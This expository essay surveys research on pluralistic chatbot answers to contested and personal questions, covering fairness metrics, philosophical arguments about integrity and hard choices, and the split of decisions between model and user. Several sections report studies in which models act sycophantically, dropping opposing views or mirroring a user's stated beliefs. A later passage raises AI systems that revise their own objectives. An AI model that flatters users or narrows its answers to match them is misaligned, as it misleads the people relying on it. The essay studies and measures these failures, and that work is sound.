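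The balanced response did best, with an average gap in approval between the sides of under 5 per cent. Each side approved of it less than 10 per cent less than a response that argued for their own side, with approval falling from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals. Giving both sides equal space didn't guarantee this result, because one side might have distrusted AI more or thought the model had chosen weak arguments for its position.

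Grok's default response had almost equal approval from both sides, but that approval was high enough to put it on the frontier for only one issue in 20. The other four default responses were more popular with liberals overall, though not on every issue.

These scores are averages on a scale of agreement where 0.5 is "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 is "agree". A score of 0.68 is between the two, not a sign that 68 per cent of people approved. Every issue had at least one response that scored above 0.60 with both sides, which is mild approval.

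The averages also hide some large losses in approval. Balanced responses lowered conservatives' approval by 26 per cent on abortion and liberals' approval by 14 per cent on moving police funds to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. Responses to heated questions received lower approval than responses to neutral ones, so a test that uses only neutral wording will probably overstate how much people approve of a chatbot's answers.

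Participants also explained what they liked and disliked. Strong dislike was rare: 4 per cent of ratings for balanced responses, against 7 per cent for default responses and 14 per cent for one-sided ones. A model sorted the comments by the complaints they contained. These were among the criticisms from people who strongly disliked a response:

| Criticism | Default | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided or unbalanced | 49% | 45% |
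| Oversimplified | 43% | 45% |
| Ignored the user's perspective or context | 26% | 23% |
| Unclear or incoherent | 10% | 20% |
| Generic or canned | 15% | 18% |
| False balance | 6% | 10% |

The figures for balanced responses come from only about 150 comments, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, 45 per cent of these critics called a response one-sided even though it gave each side a paragraph of the same length. Psychologists have often found that people with strong opinions see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, and these critics may be reacting in a similar way. Others objected to the balance itself. One wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

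The complaint about ignoring context would matter even more for a personal question. A stranger might like an answer that gave equal space to going and staying, but the person with the sick mother would want it to take account of her illness and the three-year post. Some participants also felt that weighing costs and benefits was a dehumanising way to treat a moral question.

### When the two measures disagree

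Adding a viewpoint to an answer can never lower its coverage as the formula defines it, because the number of matches can only rise or stay the same, but it can lower approval. If a chatbot adds the case against gun control to an answer that argued only in favor, the answer covers another viewpoint and opponents of gun control like it better, but supporters usually like it less. Further additions also make the answer longer and harder to read, which can lower everyone's approval.

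OvertonBench relies on people's ratings, which makes it less simple than the formula. A gun owner who gave an answer a 4 might give it a 3 after the chatbot added a long argument for stricter laws, even if the passage about gun rights stayed the same. If enough members of the group did this, the measured coverage would go down.

The measures also divide people differently. Both studies used almost the same wording for their main question on gun control, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints, while Stray and colleagues divided people into two sides. Supporters and opponents of stricter laws could therefore approve equally of an answer that doesn't represent people with a mixed position. The definition allows for more than two sides, but someone has to decide how many to use.

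Stray and colleagues suggest a method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population, where $k$ is the number of sides. With six sides, a group would need about 17 per cent of the population to be guaranteed a place. The 5 per cent with mixed views on guns would be guaranteed one only with at least 20 sides. Like any minimum level of support, this threshold can exclude a rare view that has a good argument behind it.

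Another problem with equal approval is that it gives a side with 20 per cent of the population as much influence as a side with 80 per cent. Stray and colleagues see this as a protection for minorities. Critics of formal equality would reply that treating the powerful and the powerless alike tends to preserve the existing order. Stray and colleagues answer that people often disagree about which side has more power, and that openly favouring one side would drive the other elsewhere for information. This is a reasonable defence of equal approval for a general-purpose chatbot, but it assumes that keeping everyone's trust matters more than correcting an imbalance of power.

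Perceived slant is how far people think an answer favours one party, and it differs from both coverage and equal approval. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with slant ratings that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had collected for seven of the same models and the same 15 political questions. Models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because with only seven models, two unrelated measures would show a correlation at least that strong more than a third of the time.

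Seeming neutral could plausibly conflict with representing people's views. A vague centrist answer may seem neutral to everybody while representing very few people's views, whereas an answer that states several positions clearly gives readers more to object to. A refusal might show no slant, but it would do badly on both coverage and approval.

Developers can use these measures at different stages. Low coverage shows that an answer leaves people out, and statements from the uncovered groups show what is missing. Approval from each side helps developers choose between drafts that already contain the main viewpoints, because it reflects whether the wording is fair and the answer is still readable. Developers should check validity separately, because an OvertonScore doesn't go down when an answer includes a view that nobody holds.

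### Accuracy, arguments and people outside the United States

Neither measure tests whether an answer is accurate. If a chatbot falsely claimed that a gun law had halved the number of murders, supporters might feel well represented and opponents might not know that the figure was wrong. Stray and colleagues expect equal approval to discourage such claims, because each side will object to misleading arguments against its position, but they present this as a hypothesis for future work. Equal approval also wouldn't discourage a false claim that both sides believe. Among people who strongly liked a balanced response, only 13 per cent of comments mentioned factual accuracy and 3 per cent mentioned evidence, so readers may not be checking accuracy closely.

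Both measures also fail to show whether the arguments are good. A participant in OvertonBench rates how well an answer represents their own view, and might give a 4 to a familiar slogan. In PARETO, people rated a balanced response as no fairer than one that argued for their own side, and average agreement that the response was fair was up to 2 per cent lower for the balanced one. All seven ratings also tended to rise and fall together, so people seem to use "fair" partly to mean "agrees with me". It would be useful to add a panel of people who can judge an argument they reject.

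In both studies, people rated single answers from chatbots that had no information about them. Coverage may drop when a model has information about the user's beliefs, and a high rating doesn't show how an answer affects the decision someone later makes.

All participants in both studies lived in the United States, and those in OvertonBench also had to speak English. This limits what the scores mean, even for questions that people ask everywhere. If nobody in an American sample thinks that an eldest son must live with his parents, that view won't be among the reference viewpoints on whether children should look after their parents. An answer that left it out could still get full marks, even though a user who grew up with that duty wouldn't find it mentioned.

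## Keeping the answer from becoming impersonal

A plural answer can cover every viewpoint and still disappoint the person who asked. Some people in the PARETO study complained that balanced responses ignored the user's perspective or context. People who call an answer impersonal can mean at least three things:

- It addresses nobody in particular. It would read the same if the mother had a broken wrist instead of Parkinson's disease.
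- It comes from nobody in particular. No one takes a stance or has to answer for the advice.
- It reasons from no one's standpoint. It gives only reasons that anybody could have, and leaves out those that hold for this user alone, such as a promise to this parent.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, gives an example of impersonal advice in which someone asks about end-of-life care for a parent and gets general remarks about autonomy and beneficence. Lang thinks such advice has little use in a hard choice and can be alienating, and quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow: "ethical dilemmas are problems for particular people". More personal advice would still leave the decision to the user, but it could remind them of past commitments or show what each option would involve for them.

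The complaint that AI advice comes from nobody is partly a complaint about hidden values. AI and Faith's *The Impossibility of Neutral Wisdom*, an essay by the founder of a Christian AI assistant, argues that a chatbot takes a side when it treats the choice between career and family as a matter of personal preference, because it puts autonomy above obligation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) adds that when a model holds a position without disclosing it, the position spreads into many users' decisions.

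A plural answer avoids some of this if it presents a duty as a duty rather than a preference, as in "Some would stay because a child owes this to a parent." The chatbot can also tell the user where its list of viewpoints came from. Whether it should add its own opinion depends on how much of the decision belongs to the user. But no wording makes a chatbot answerable in the way a relative is, since a sister who says "go" may end up visiting their mother twice as often.

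### Williams on integrity

Bernard Williams made the best-known argument that impersonal reasoning leaves something out. He directed it at utilitarianism in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), using two cases. George, a chemist with a family to support, can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener rival will take it. Jim, a traveller, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one.

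The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Utilitarianism judges actions by their outcomes, so people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do.
2. It follows that George should take the job and Jim should shoot.
3. But people build their lives around certain projects and commitments, such as George's opposition to these weapons.
4. Utilitarianism requires George to count his commitment as one item in a total, and to set it aside whenever other people's plans change the total.
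5. This cuts George off from the convictions that make his actions his own. Williams called it "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

Williams allowed that Jim should perhaps shoot. He objected to the idea that the answer is obvious once someone has done the sum.

Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of teaching notes, gives a gentler example. The writer looks after a son who is far from the neediest child in the world, and would give him less attention if the aim were to help children in general. Likewise, the user's mother is not the neediest person with Parkinson's disease, but the user has a reason to stay because she is their mother.

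A utilitarian might try to include such commitments by counting how bad George would feel afterwards. Williams argues in *Against Utilitarianism*, reprinted from the same essay, that this is confused. If George feels bad because he thinks he did wrong, he is mistaken by utilitarian standards, so the feeling can't be what makes the choice wrong. A chatbot can make a similar mistake by writing "You might feel guilty if you leave" to someone who has made a promise, because the promise is a reason to stay even if they would feel no guilt.

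Defenders of impartial ethics reply that a standard for judging actions need not be a method for making decisions. Smart held that a utilitarian will often do better to act from habit than to calculate. The philosopher Peter Railton later extended this reply to love, arguing that a person can care for a parent directly, without calculating, as long as they would change their ways if living like this did more harm than good. Another reply is that a commitment can be central to someone's life and still be a bad one, and that George's children need the money whatever he thinks of the laboratory.

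Williams's followers can answer that Railton still justifies the bond with a parent by its results. A chatbot doesn't have to settle this open dispute, because both sides agree that someone who has made a promise should take that promise into account. Even a plural answer, which doesn't add everything up as a utilitarian would, can leave out the promise if it draws its viewpoints only from polls or lists of general values. The impartial side also adds to the answer, because the mother's interests count however much the job means to the user.

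### How people judge advisers who take no side

There is little evidence on how people judge plural answers from AI, especially answers about their own decisions. In Russo and colleagues' study, participants showed almost no preference for plural answers over ordinary ones. Participants in the PARETO study rated answers to strangers' questions about policy.

Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a study in which people rated language models' responses to moral quandaries as more trustworthy, reliable and nuanced than those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times. So people don't always mind that advice comes from a machine. The article also describes a study in which a model's moral advice changed with the wording of the question, and people who read the advice tended to act on it while believing that it hadn't swayed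 them. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that advice is good. Neither study, as the article describes it, compared an adviser who took a side with one who declined to, so they don't show the disadvantages of declining.

The article also describes students who predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. They expected a factual profile of the other person to help most, but they predicted better after reading how another student had found a date with that person. A chatbot has no experience of its own to offer, but it might make a viewpoint more useful by quoting someone who stayed with a sick parent or moved away, as long as the account is real.

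### Asking about commitments before listing options

The simplest way to find out what matters to a user is to ask. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) lists several ways an AI system could learn a person's values. The system could survey them, ask questions to fill particular gaps, watch what they do, compare them with similar people, or learn from their reactions to its advice. The paper also cites a proposal for an assistant that would ask whether an act meant "crossing a line you promised yourself or another you wouldn't cross", and whether the person would feel shame afterwards. If Williams is right, the question about promises matters more, because it can reveal a reason and not only a feeling.

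Before answering the question about the job, a chatbot could ask:

> Have you promised your mother, or anyone else, anything that affects this? And have you faced a choice like it before?

Neither question asks which way the user is leaning, because a model that is told the user's opinion may leave out opposing views.

The chatbot should then tie each option to facts the user has given. It could write "A three-year post is a long time when someone has Parkinson's disease and lives alone" rather than "Some people value their independence," which could appear in an answer to anyone. Developers can check for this by changing one fact, such as the length of the post, and seeing whether the answer changes where it should.

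Asking users questions also carries risks. O'Neill and colleagues warn that this kind of advice depends on sensitive information about people's morals, and that users may adopt beliefs without adequate reasons. Asking two questions in one conversation is less risky than keeping a permanent profile.

### Steering by stated attributes

Developers can also describe the user's values in numbers and choose a response to match. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, call their version few-shot comparative regression. It chooses among responses that already exist:

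1. A profile sets a target between 0 and 1 for each of several attributes, such as care, fairness, liberty and loyalty.
2. For each attribute, a language model reads a definition and five similar questions whose responses already have scores. It then scores all the new responses together, giving a reason before each score.
3. A formula measures how far each response's scores are from the targets, and the program picks the closest response.

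The formula is the ordinary distance between two points:

$$d(y) = \sqrt{\sum_{k} (s_k(y) - t_k)^2}$$

where $s_k(y)$ is response $y$'s score on attribute $k$ and $t_k$ is the target. Suppose that the user's profile has 0.9 for loyalty and 0.4 for liberty, and that the model scores three responses to the job question like this:

| Response | Loyalty | Liberty | Distance from the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
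| Stay | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Ask for a one-year contract | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Go | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.78 |

The program would pick "stay".

Adams and colleagues tested the method on 336 moral questions from Reddit and on 500 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates responses on qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. A choice counted as correct if people's labels for that response were the closest to the target. The table compares the method with simply describing the profile in the prompt. The results for each approach are either an average over five attempts or based on the majority choice.

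| Test and model | Profile in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|
| Moral questions, Llama with 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions, Llama with 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama with 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama with 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

HelpSteer2 has two responses to each prompt, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The method beat prompting every time, but on moral questions the gain was only 3 to 4 points, and using the much larger model hardly helped. Part of the advantage comes from the models' bias towards responses that score high on every value, which makes it hard for them to follow a profile that specifies low scores. Scoring the responses first and then using a formula to choose between them reduces this problem.

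These results don't show that users would feel better understood, because Adams and colleagues didn't run a user study. The profile also leaves out the kind of reason Williams had in mind. A loyalty score of 0.9 could describe someone devoted to their mother or someone devoted to their employer, and it doesn't record any promise made to either.

The method also picks a single response, so in the example the user wouldn't see the case for going. A developer could instead write several drafts that each include all the main viewpoints, and use the profile to choose the one whose emphasis fits the user best. Adams and colleagues didn't test this.

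### Co-reasoning and the anchoring problem

Lang proposes an adviser that gets to know its user over time. It would keep a description of the user as they are and another of the person they want to become, and give advice meant to bring the two closer together.

The difficulty is that people change their minds about who they want to be. Suppose that the user told the adviser last year that they wanted to be someone their family could rely on. When the job offer comes, the adviser mentions this, and the user replies, "That isn't me." Lang calls the adviser's difficulty the anchoring problem. It can "drop anchor" and hold the user to last year's values, or it can "chase the horizon" and accept whatever the user says now. The right response depends on why the user disagrees:

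- The adviser may have been wrong about the user. Someone who says "I never thought that" may be correcting an error.
- The user's values may have changed. "I no longer think that" is a sign of this.
- The user may still hold the old value but disown it because it has become costly. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment akrasia, or weakness of will.

Weakness of will is hard to detect because an excuse can sound like a change of heart. Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser might ask what has changed, or whether the user has found a commitment too demanding before and kept it anyway. If the change is sudden, large and poorly explained, the adviser asks for more explanation. The user has to explain why the adviser should believe the value has changed, but doesn't have to justify the value itself.

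Several features of this model are meant to prevent value hijacking, where the adviser takes over the user's values or decisions. The user takes part in the reasoning and makes the final choice. The adviser must explain its doubts. It must also treat what the user says as evidence, and can't replace it with data about their behaviour. It can decline to update its description of the user, but it can't veto what they do. Lang also suggests it should influence users as little as possible by default, since people tend to trust machines too much. A user who hears that they are "really" a family person may come to believe it and act on it.

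These safeguards don't fully protect someone whose values have changed but who can't explain why. The adviser would keep its old description of the user's values and base later advice on values the user no longer holds. Lang recognises the danger of siding with a person's settled judgment, and cites Huckleberry Finn, who helps a man escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. Lang's case for co-reasoning is also philosophical and includes no trial with users.

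A chatbot can use a modest version of this approach by mentioning that the user's current question suggests a different view from their earlier statements, asking what has changed, and including the viewpoints on both sides in the meantime.

### When knowing the user narrows the answer

Personal information can help a model give relevant advice, but it can also enable sycophancy, the model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe. Mundada and colleagues tested the effect of sycophancy with PluralEval, their benchmark that uses a model to judge which viewpoints from an online discussion a response expresses. They used about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities covering economics, politics and personal conflicts. To test coverage, they chose threads with many contradictory views and asked a model to list, for example, ten opinions that people might hold about the question.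 They then repeated the task with a prompt that revealed what the user believed.

Mundada and colleagues found that coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief, because models suppressed opposing views. As an invented example, suppose people hold six viewpoints on the job abroad and a model lists four of them, a coverage of 0.67. If the user then says that a child belongs with a sick parent and the model drops the two views that favour leaving, coverage falls to 0.33. The finding is striking because the task was to list other people's opinions, which don't change when the user reveals a belief.

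The user's belief also distorted the models' estimates of how popular each opinion was. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to identify which of two viewpoints had received more votes in a thread about a personal conflict. Its accuracy fell from 77.4 to 71.2 per cent when the prompt included the user's belief. A chatbot that reports how much support each view has, to avoid false balance, could therefore exaggerate support for the user's own view.

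The coverage scores are probably too high. On a sample of 100 pairs, the judging model agreed with human raters 80 per cent of the time, and most of its errors were accepting opinions that were related but not the same. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons still hold because the judge is equally lenient with every model. That is plausible, but the main comparison also requires the judge to be equally lenient before and after the prompt reveals a belief. A reviewer of the paper also noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male.

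*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that today's chatbots fail at pluralism mainly because they agree too readily, not because they cover too few views. PluralEval's results suggest the two failures are connected, since chatbots can leave out other views when they agree with the user.

Users don't have to state an opinion to have this effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in three countries, and found that the models' stances also shifted with the user's terminology and the assumptions behind a question. Asking about "abandoning" a parent or "finally" living abroad gives a clue to the user's view. *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (2025) found that the risk of a model mirroring its user grows over long conversations and depends on how the system's memory is designed. Lang's adviser, which relies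 on a long shared history, would be especially exposed to this risk.

Training may reduce the problem. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a training method, PlurPO, on stories about personal conflicts, each told from both sides. A sycophantic model tells both narrators that they did nothing wrong. The model trained with PlurPO did this least often, and it didn't overcorrect by mostly blaming whoever was speaking. The test looked at the model's verdicts rather than which viewpoints it included, but developers could test a plural answer in a similar way. They could ask the job question once as the child and once as the mother, and check that the same viewpoints appear in both answers.

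### Group labels

A chatbot might also guess a user's values from their nationality, sex, income or politics. If the user mentions growing up in Vietnam, it might assume that they put duty to their parents first. Many people from Vietnam would, but this user might have taken the job offer seriously because they don't.

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such labels help a model match a group's answers. They adapted four small open models to 13 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, women and people with low incomes, and compared the models' choices with survey answers. On questions where groups' most common answers differed, an unadapted model picked a given group's most common answer 29.1 per cent of the time. Adding a one-line description of the group raised this to only 30.2 per cent. The most effective training method, which used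 between 13,500 and 28,170 pairs of replies for each group, raised it to 40.6 per cent.

A model with a perfect score would still misrepresent many people, because the score counts only each group's most common answer. If 45 per cent of a group would stay with a sick parent, 30 per cent would go and 25 per cent would compromise, a model that always answered "stay" for that group would be wrong about most of its members.

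Training also helped some groups more than others. Women gained about three times as much as men, and Democrats, whom the models already matched better, gained more than Republicans. Training changed how sycophantic the models were too, even on test questions that contained no information about the user's group. These changes differed between groups and often went in opposite directions, so an average would hide most of them. For example, a model could flatter users less in its style but give in to them more on substance.

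A group label should therefore lead the chatbot to ask about the user's values rather than assume them. The chatbot could ask whether the user's family or community has expectations about caring for parents, and whether the user shares them.

### A more personal plural answer

Suppose that the chatbot asks its two questions about the job abroad. The user replies that they promised their father, before he died, that their mother could stay in her own home. They also turned down a similar post six years ago. The plural answer might then read:

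> Your promise to your father matters here, but people would disagree about what it requires of you. Some would stay. They would say that he was relying on you and not on a care agency, and that your mother will need more help at home as her Parkinson's gets worse. Others would go. They would say that you promised she could stay in her home, not that you would live nearby, and that your new salary might pay for the care that keeps her there. You've already given up one post like this, and they would say that you have a life of your own to build. A third group would put your mother's wishes first, saying that you made the promise for her sake, so she can release you from it. You haven't mentioned what she wants, or whether she knows about the offer. You could also ask for one year instead of three. That would let you come home sooner if she got worse, but she would still spend that year without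 you nearby, and your employer might say no. Her doctor can tell you how much help she is likely to need over the next three years. If anyone else would have to look after her while you were away, it would be worth talking to them before you decide.

Unlike the earlier version, this one includes the mother's wishes and treats the promise as a reason whose meaning people dispute, not as a source of guilt. It is more than twice as long, and some users will like it less because it gives space to a view they reject. It can't make the chatbot accountable for what happens, but it refers the user to people who will have to live with the result.

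Developers can check whether sycophancy changes an answer like this by adding "I'm leaning towards going" to the user's message, and then replacing it with "I'm leaning towards staying". Both answers should still include all four options, each with its best argument.

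## Dividing the decision between the model and the user

Even an answer that takes account of the user's promise to their father leaves somebody to decide about the job abroad. The chatbot and the user can divide that work in four ways:

- The chatbot only informs. It explains how Parkinson's disease usually progresses, what home care costs and which positions people take on choices like this one.
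- The chatbot removes inferior options and hands over the rest. If the user has a second, worse offer in the same foreign city, it drops that one and returns going, staying and the one-year contract.
- The chatbot recommends an option, and the user may overrule it. It might write, "I'd ask for the one-year contract, because you could come home sooner if your mother got worse."
- The chatbot decides under values that the user set beforehand. The user might have told it in January to refuse any post more than three hours from their mother, so it declines the offer by email.

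Informing leaves the most to the user, but the choice of facts can still sway the decision. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang imagines a career app that reports the percentage of people with a similar psychological profile who succeeded as lawyers and as graphic designers. The app would nudge people towards whatever was counted as success in its data. On the job question, a chatbot that gave salary figures but not how often people abroad get home to see a parent would nudge the user towards going.

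A chatbot can safely remove an option if another option beats it on everything the user cares about, as with the worse offer in the same city. The job at a remote station with no telephone, from an earlier example, doesn't meet this condition because it was slightly better for the user's career than the original job. A chatbot that leaves it out is judging that hardly anyone would accept such isolation for a small career gain. That is probably right, but the chatbot should tell the user what it left out and why.

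A recommendation that comes with reasons shows the user how the chatbot ranked the values. The user can then reject the ranking as well as the conclusion, but this protects only users who are willing to overrule a machine.

Letting the model decide under preset values saves the user the most effort but carries the most risk, because the user sets the values before knowing the case. The three-hour rule made sense in January, but less so if the mother has since arranged to move in with her sister, and a chatbot that declines by email gives the user no chance to say so. Letting the chatbot book flights home under preset values would be harmless.

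### Chang's case for returning hard choices

Some technologists want to ban machines from ever making a choice in a person's place. Chang thinks that nobody could enforce such a ban and that it comes too late, since algorithms already decide what news people read and who qualifies for a mortgage. Chang would let machines make easy choices but have them recognise the hard ones, where the options are on a par. In a passage that Wang quotes, Chang proposes that the machine should then "halt its processing and await human input". The argument runs roughly as follows:

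1. When two options are on a par, the facts about them don't give a person more reason to choose one than the other.
2. The person can create such a reason by committing to something about one option, such as being there as their mother gets worse.
3. Nobody else can make that commitment for them. A machine can at most predict it.
4. A machine that picks an option by itself therefore acts without the reason that would have justified the choice.
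5. So machines should return hard choices to people.

The idea that a commitment creates a reason comes from *Hard Choices*. Many reasons come from outside us, such as the mother's living alone, but Chang thinks that others come from the will. Someone who commits to a spouse gives the spouse's needs a weight they didn't have before, and people can do the same with a career or a place to live. The promise to the father depended on his accepting it, but the user can make a commitment alone and can take it back. Two people with the same job offer and equally ill mothers could commit in opposite ways, and each would then have most reason to do what they had chosen. If this is right, there is no answer for the chatbot to find until the user commits.

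According to Cheng (2025), in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang accepts that machines can predict how people would commit, but holds that human and machine values will diverge if the person never actually commits. *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell*, compares such machines to well-meaning parents who might pick a respectable career and a suitable spouse for their child. Neither would be a bad choice, but the child would become the person the parents wanted.

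One worry about this argument is that people could justify anything by committing to it. Chang replies that a commitment works only within the limits set by other reasons, so nobody can will themselves a reason to commit murder. It is less clear why a commitment that no prior reason favoured should justify a choice any better than a coin toss. Chang compares making a commitment to giving a word a new meaning, where the attempt presupposes that one can succeed. But people sometimes attempt things that turn out to be impossible, so the comparison won't convince everyone.

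Chang also allows that people can drift instead of committing. Drifting means choosing an option without putting themselves behind it, perhaps because it is the easiest or would please their parents. *Hard Choices* counts drifting as a rational response to a hard choice, so a user who goes along with the chatbot's pick hasn't been irrational. But they have passed up a chance to shape their own life, which Chang calls "a shame" in the Cherwell interview. The argument is therefore a good reason for a chatbot to offer to let the user make a hard choice, but a weaker reason to refuse someone who says, "Just pick one."

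The argument also depends on parity. If hard choices are hard only because people don't know enough, one option is better all along, and a model with more information could identify it. For the job offer, that information would include how fast the mother's illness will progress and how the user will feel about the move two years later, which nobody can work out from a few messages. Still, on this view the case for returning hard choices to the user would weaken as models gained more information.

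Another reason to leave the job decision to the user is that adults are entitled to run their own lives, even when a choice is easy and they get it wrong. A doctor who knows which treatment is best still needs the patient's consent. This reason doesn't depend on parity, and it seems a firmer basis for leaving personal decisions to the user than the theory of commitment. But the mother has the same right, so it doesn't entitle the user to decide everything that affects her.

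Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's attempt to turn the proposal into software. In recruitment, the system would rank candidates where it could and flag hard choices to the hiring committee, whose members would say which values matter most. Their answer would change how the algorithm handled later cases. For personal decisions, the team is prototyping an app that works out whether a choice is hard, goes through the values at stake and asks the user what they could commit to. The project lasts a year and uses simplified "toy" models. The approach also needs a model that can tell hard choices from easy ones, and there is not yet good evidence that language models can do this reliably.

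### Queloz's argument from conflicting truths

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, starts from an optimistic remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei suggested that models could overcome gaps and errors in their training data because "all the true things are connected in the world", while lies don't fit in. Queloz accepts that this may work for subjects like geography but doubts that it works for values:

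1. In a subject such as geography, truths support one another. A person who is missing one can often infer it from the others, and a contradiction is a sign of error.
2. If value pluralism is right, truths about values can conflict without either being an error.
3. So a model can't fill gaps in what it has learned about values, or correct mistakes, by checking what fits with everything else.
4. When values conflict, someone has to judge which matters more in the case at hand. If the case concerns a person's own life, that judgment falls to them.
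5. So the less truths about values form a system, the less people can leave their decisions to a model.

Queloz borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single X. Someone who knows that the X is in the middle row, but not in that row's right-hand square, can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. Values seem to work differently. A model might learn that the user puts loyalty above money and honesty above politeness, but it can't infer whether loyalty to a mother outweighs a vocation. If the user feels that they ought to stay and also that they ought to go, that doesn't necessarily mean one of the thoughts is false, and whichever they act on, the other may persist as regret.

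The claim that a model can't fill gaps is too strong. If it would be wrong to break a promise to a brother for a small gain, it would normally be wrong to break the same promise to a sister, and a model can infer one from the other. Queloz argues that truths about values are largely unsystematic and so correspondingly harder to model, which still allows some inferences like this. Russo and colleagues found that models matched people's moral verdicts well when people agreed and badly when they were divided. This fits Queloz's argument but doesn't confirm it, because chatbot training could produce the same pattern by pushing models towards a single verdict.

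People can't fill these gaps by inference either, so the lack of a system doesn't by itself show that a person should decide instead of a model. The argument therefore depends on the claim that judgments about a person's life are that person's to make. Queloz supports this claim by separating two meanings of "What should I do?" One is what the relevant considerations recommend, which a friend or a chatbot could answer. The other is what to do now, given that recommendation. The user could hear that they should stay, accept every reason for it, and still wonder whether to go. Even someone who decided always to obey the chatbot would have to decide when and how to carry out its advice.

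This shows that a chatbot's advice can't replace the user's decision, but it doesn't rule out recommendations, which Queloz accepts. Queloz also concedes that the personal question would remain even if all values fitted into a perfect system. Pluralism makes such judgments more frequent, but the user's authority to make them doesn't come from it. The point about carrying out advice is weaker for AI agents that act for people, because a program that can accept the job, give up the lease and book the flight could also determine when and how to do these things.

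Chang thinks that when a user decides, they create a reason by an act of will. Queloz thinks they may instead discover what matters most to them, and that only they can discover it. A chatbot can allow for both views by asking which past choices the user is glad they made and which option they would be prepared to stand behind from now on.

### When there is no time to ask

A self-driving car has to divide risk between its passengers and other people on the road many times a minute. Wang points out that handing each hard choice back to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous. The same is probably true of automated trading and some medical and military systems. Wang also notes that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without expecting it to recognise hard ones. Involving a person makes most sense when choices are infrequent and there is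 time to think, as with the job offer.

If nobody can step in, a machine could pick at random, but Chang and Wang disagree about whether that is acceptable. Chang holds that tossing a coin is never "intrinsically" permissible between options that are on a par, meaning that nothing about how the options compare would justify it. Chang allows a coin toss if a person doesn't know which option is better, if the options can't be compared, or if it is indeterminate which one they should choose. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, even if neither is better and they aren't equal, but agrees that a coin toss would often be out of place in a choice as grave as the one Sartre's student faced.

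The two philosophers differ less in practice than it seems. Chang's rule allows tossing a coin for other reasons, such as saving time, which would presumably apply when a car has half a second to act. It might also apply to someone planning a holiday who would rather spend the time on something else. The disagreement matters more when a decision is unhurried and has serious consequences, but in those cases both philosophers would want a person to deliberate.

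The last option is for the machine to resolve the hard choice itself. Wang defines this as moving from no preference to a preference by deliberating, without learning new facts. People can do this because they can reconsider what they want. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives in a comparable way, and calls this the resolution problem.

In the jury described earlier, two reward models disagreed about whether to go or stay. A programmer could settle this by deleting one of them or averaging their weights. That would give the program an answer, but no reason to trust the weights it ended up with more than the ones it lost. To resolve the choice in Wang's sense, the program would have to start to care differently about career and family.

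Some systems already adjust their own reward models. Wang replies that they do so under higher-level rules that people wrote for their own purposes. A critic could answer that people's ability to change their minds comes from evolution and upbringing, yet their decisions are still their own. A language model can also write a paragraph that begins undecided and ends with a firm preference. That is weak evidence that it has resolved anything, because a fresh copy given the same question might end with the opposite preference.

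It isn't clear that developers should want machines with this ability. A system that can revise its objectives might start to pursue ones its users reject, and its decisions would be harder to explain. But Wang suggests that if people ever hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, the agents would have to resolve those choices, because picking at random breaks the link between an agent's internal state and its actions. Wang leaves the question open. A chatbot advising on the job offer doesn't need the ability, since the user can resolve the choice.

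### Choices that bind many people

When a donated liver becomes available, someone has to receive it within hours, and the others on the waiting list do not. Each patient can't settle this by a personal commitment. In the American study mentioned earlier, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated seven kinds of rule for sharing livers, using patient records from 2010 and 2011. One kind first offers the liver to the most urgent patients within 600 nautical miles. It then ranks everyone else in the country by a score:

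$$\text{score} = \text{severity of illness} - \lambda \times \text{distance from the donor hospital}$$

The number $\lambda$ determines how much distance counts. Suppose one patient has a severity of 34 and is 400 miles away, and another has a severity of 30 and is 50 miles away. With $\lambda = 0.01$, their scores are 30 and 29.5, so the sicker patient gets the liver. With $\lambda = 0.02$, their scores are 26 and 29, so the nearer patient gets it. If $\lambda$ is zero, distance doesn't count. Sending organs farther helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but it costs more and keeps the liver without a blood supply for longer.

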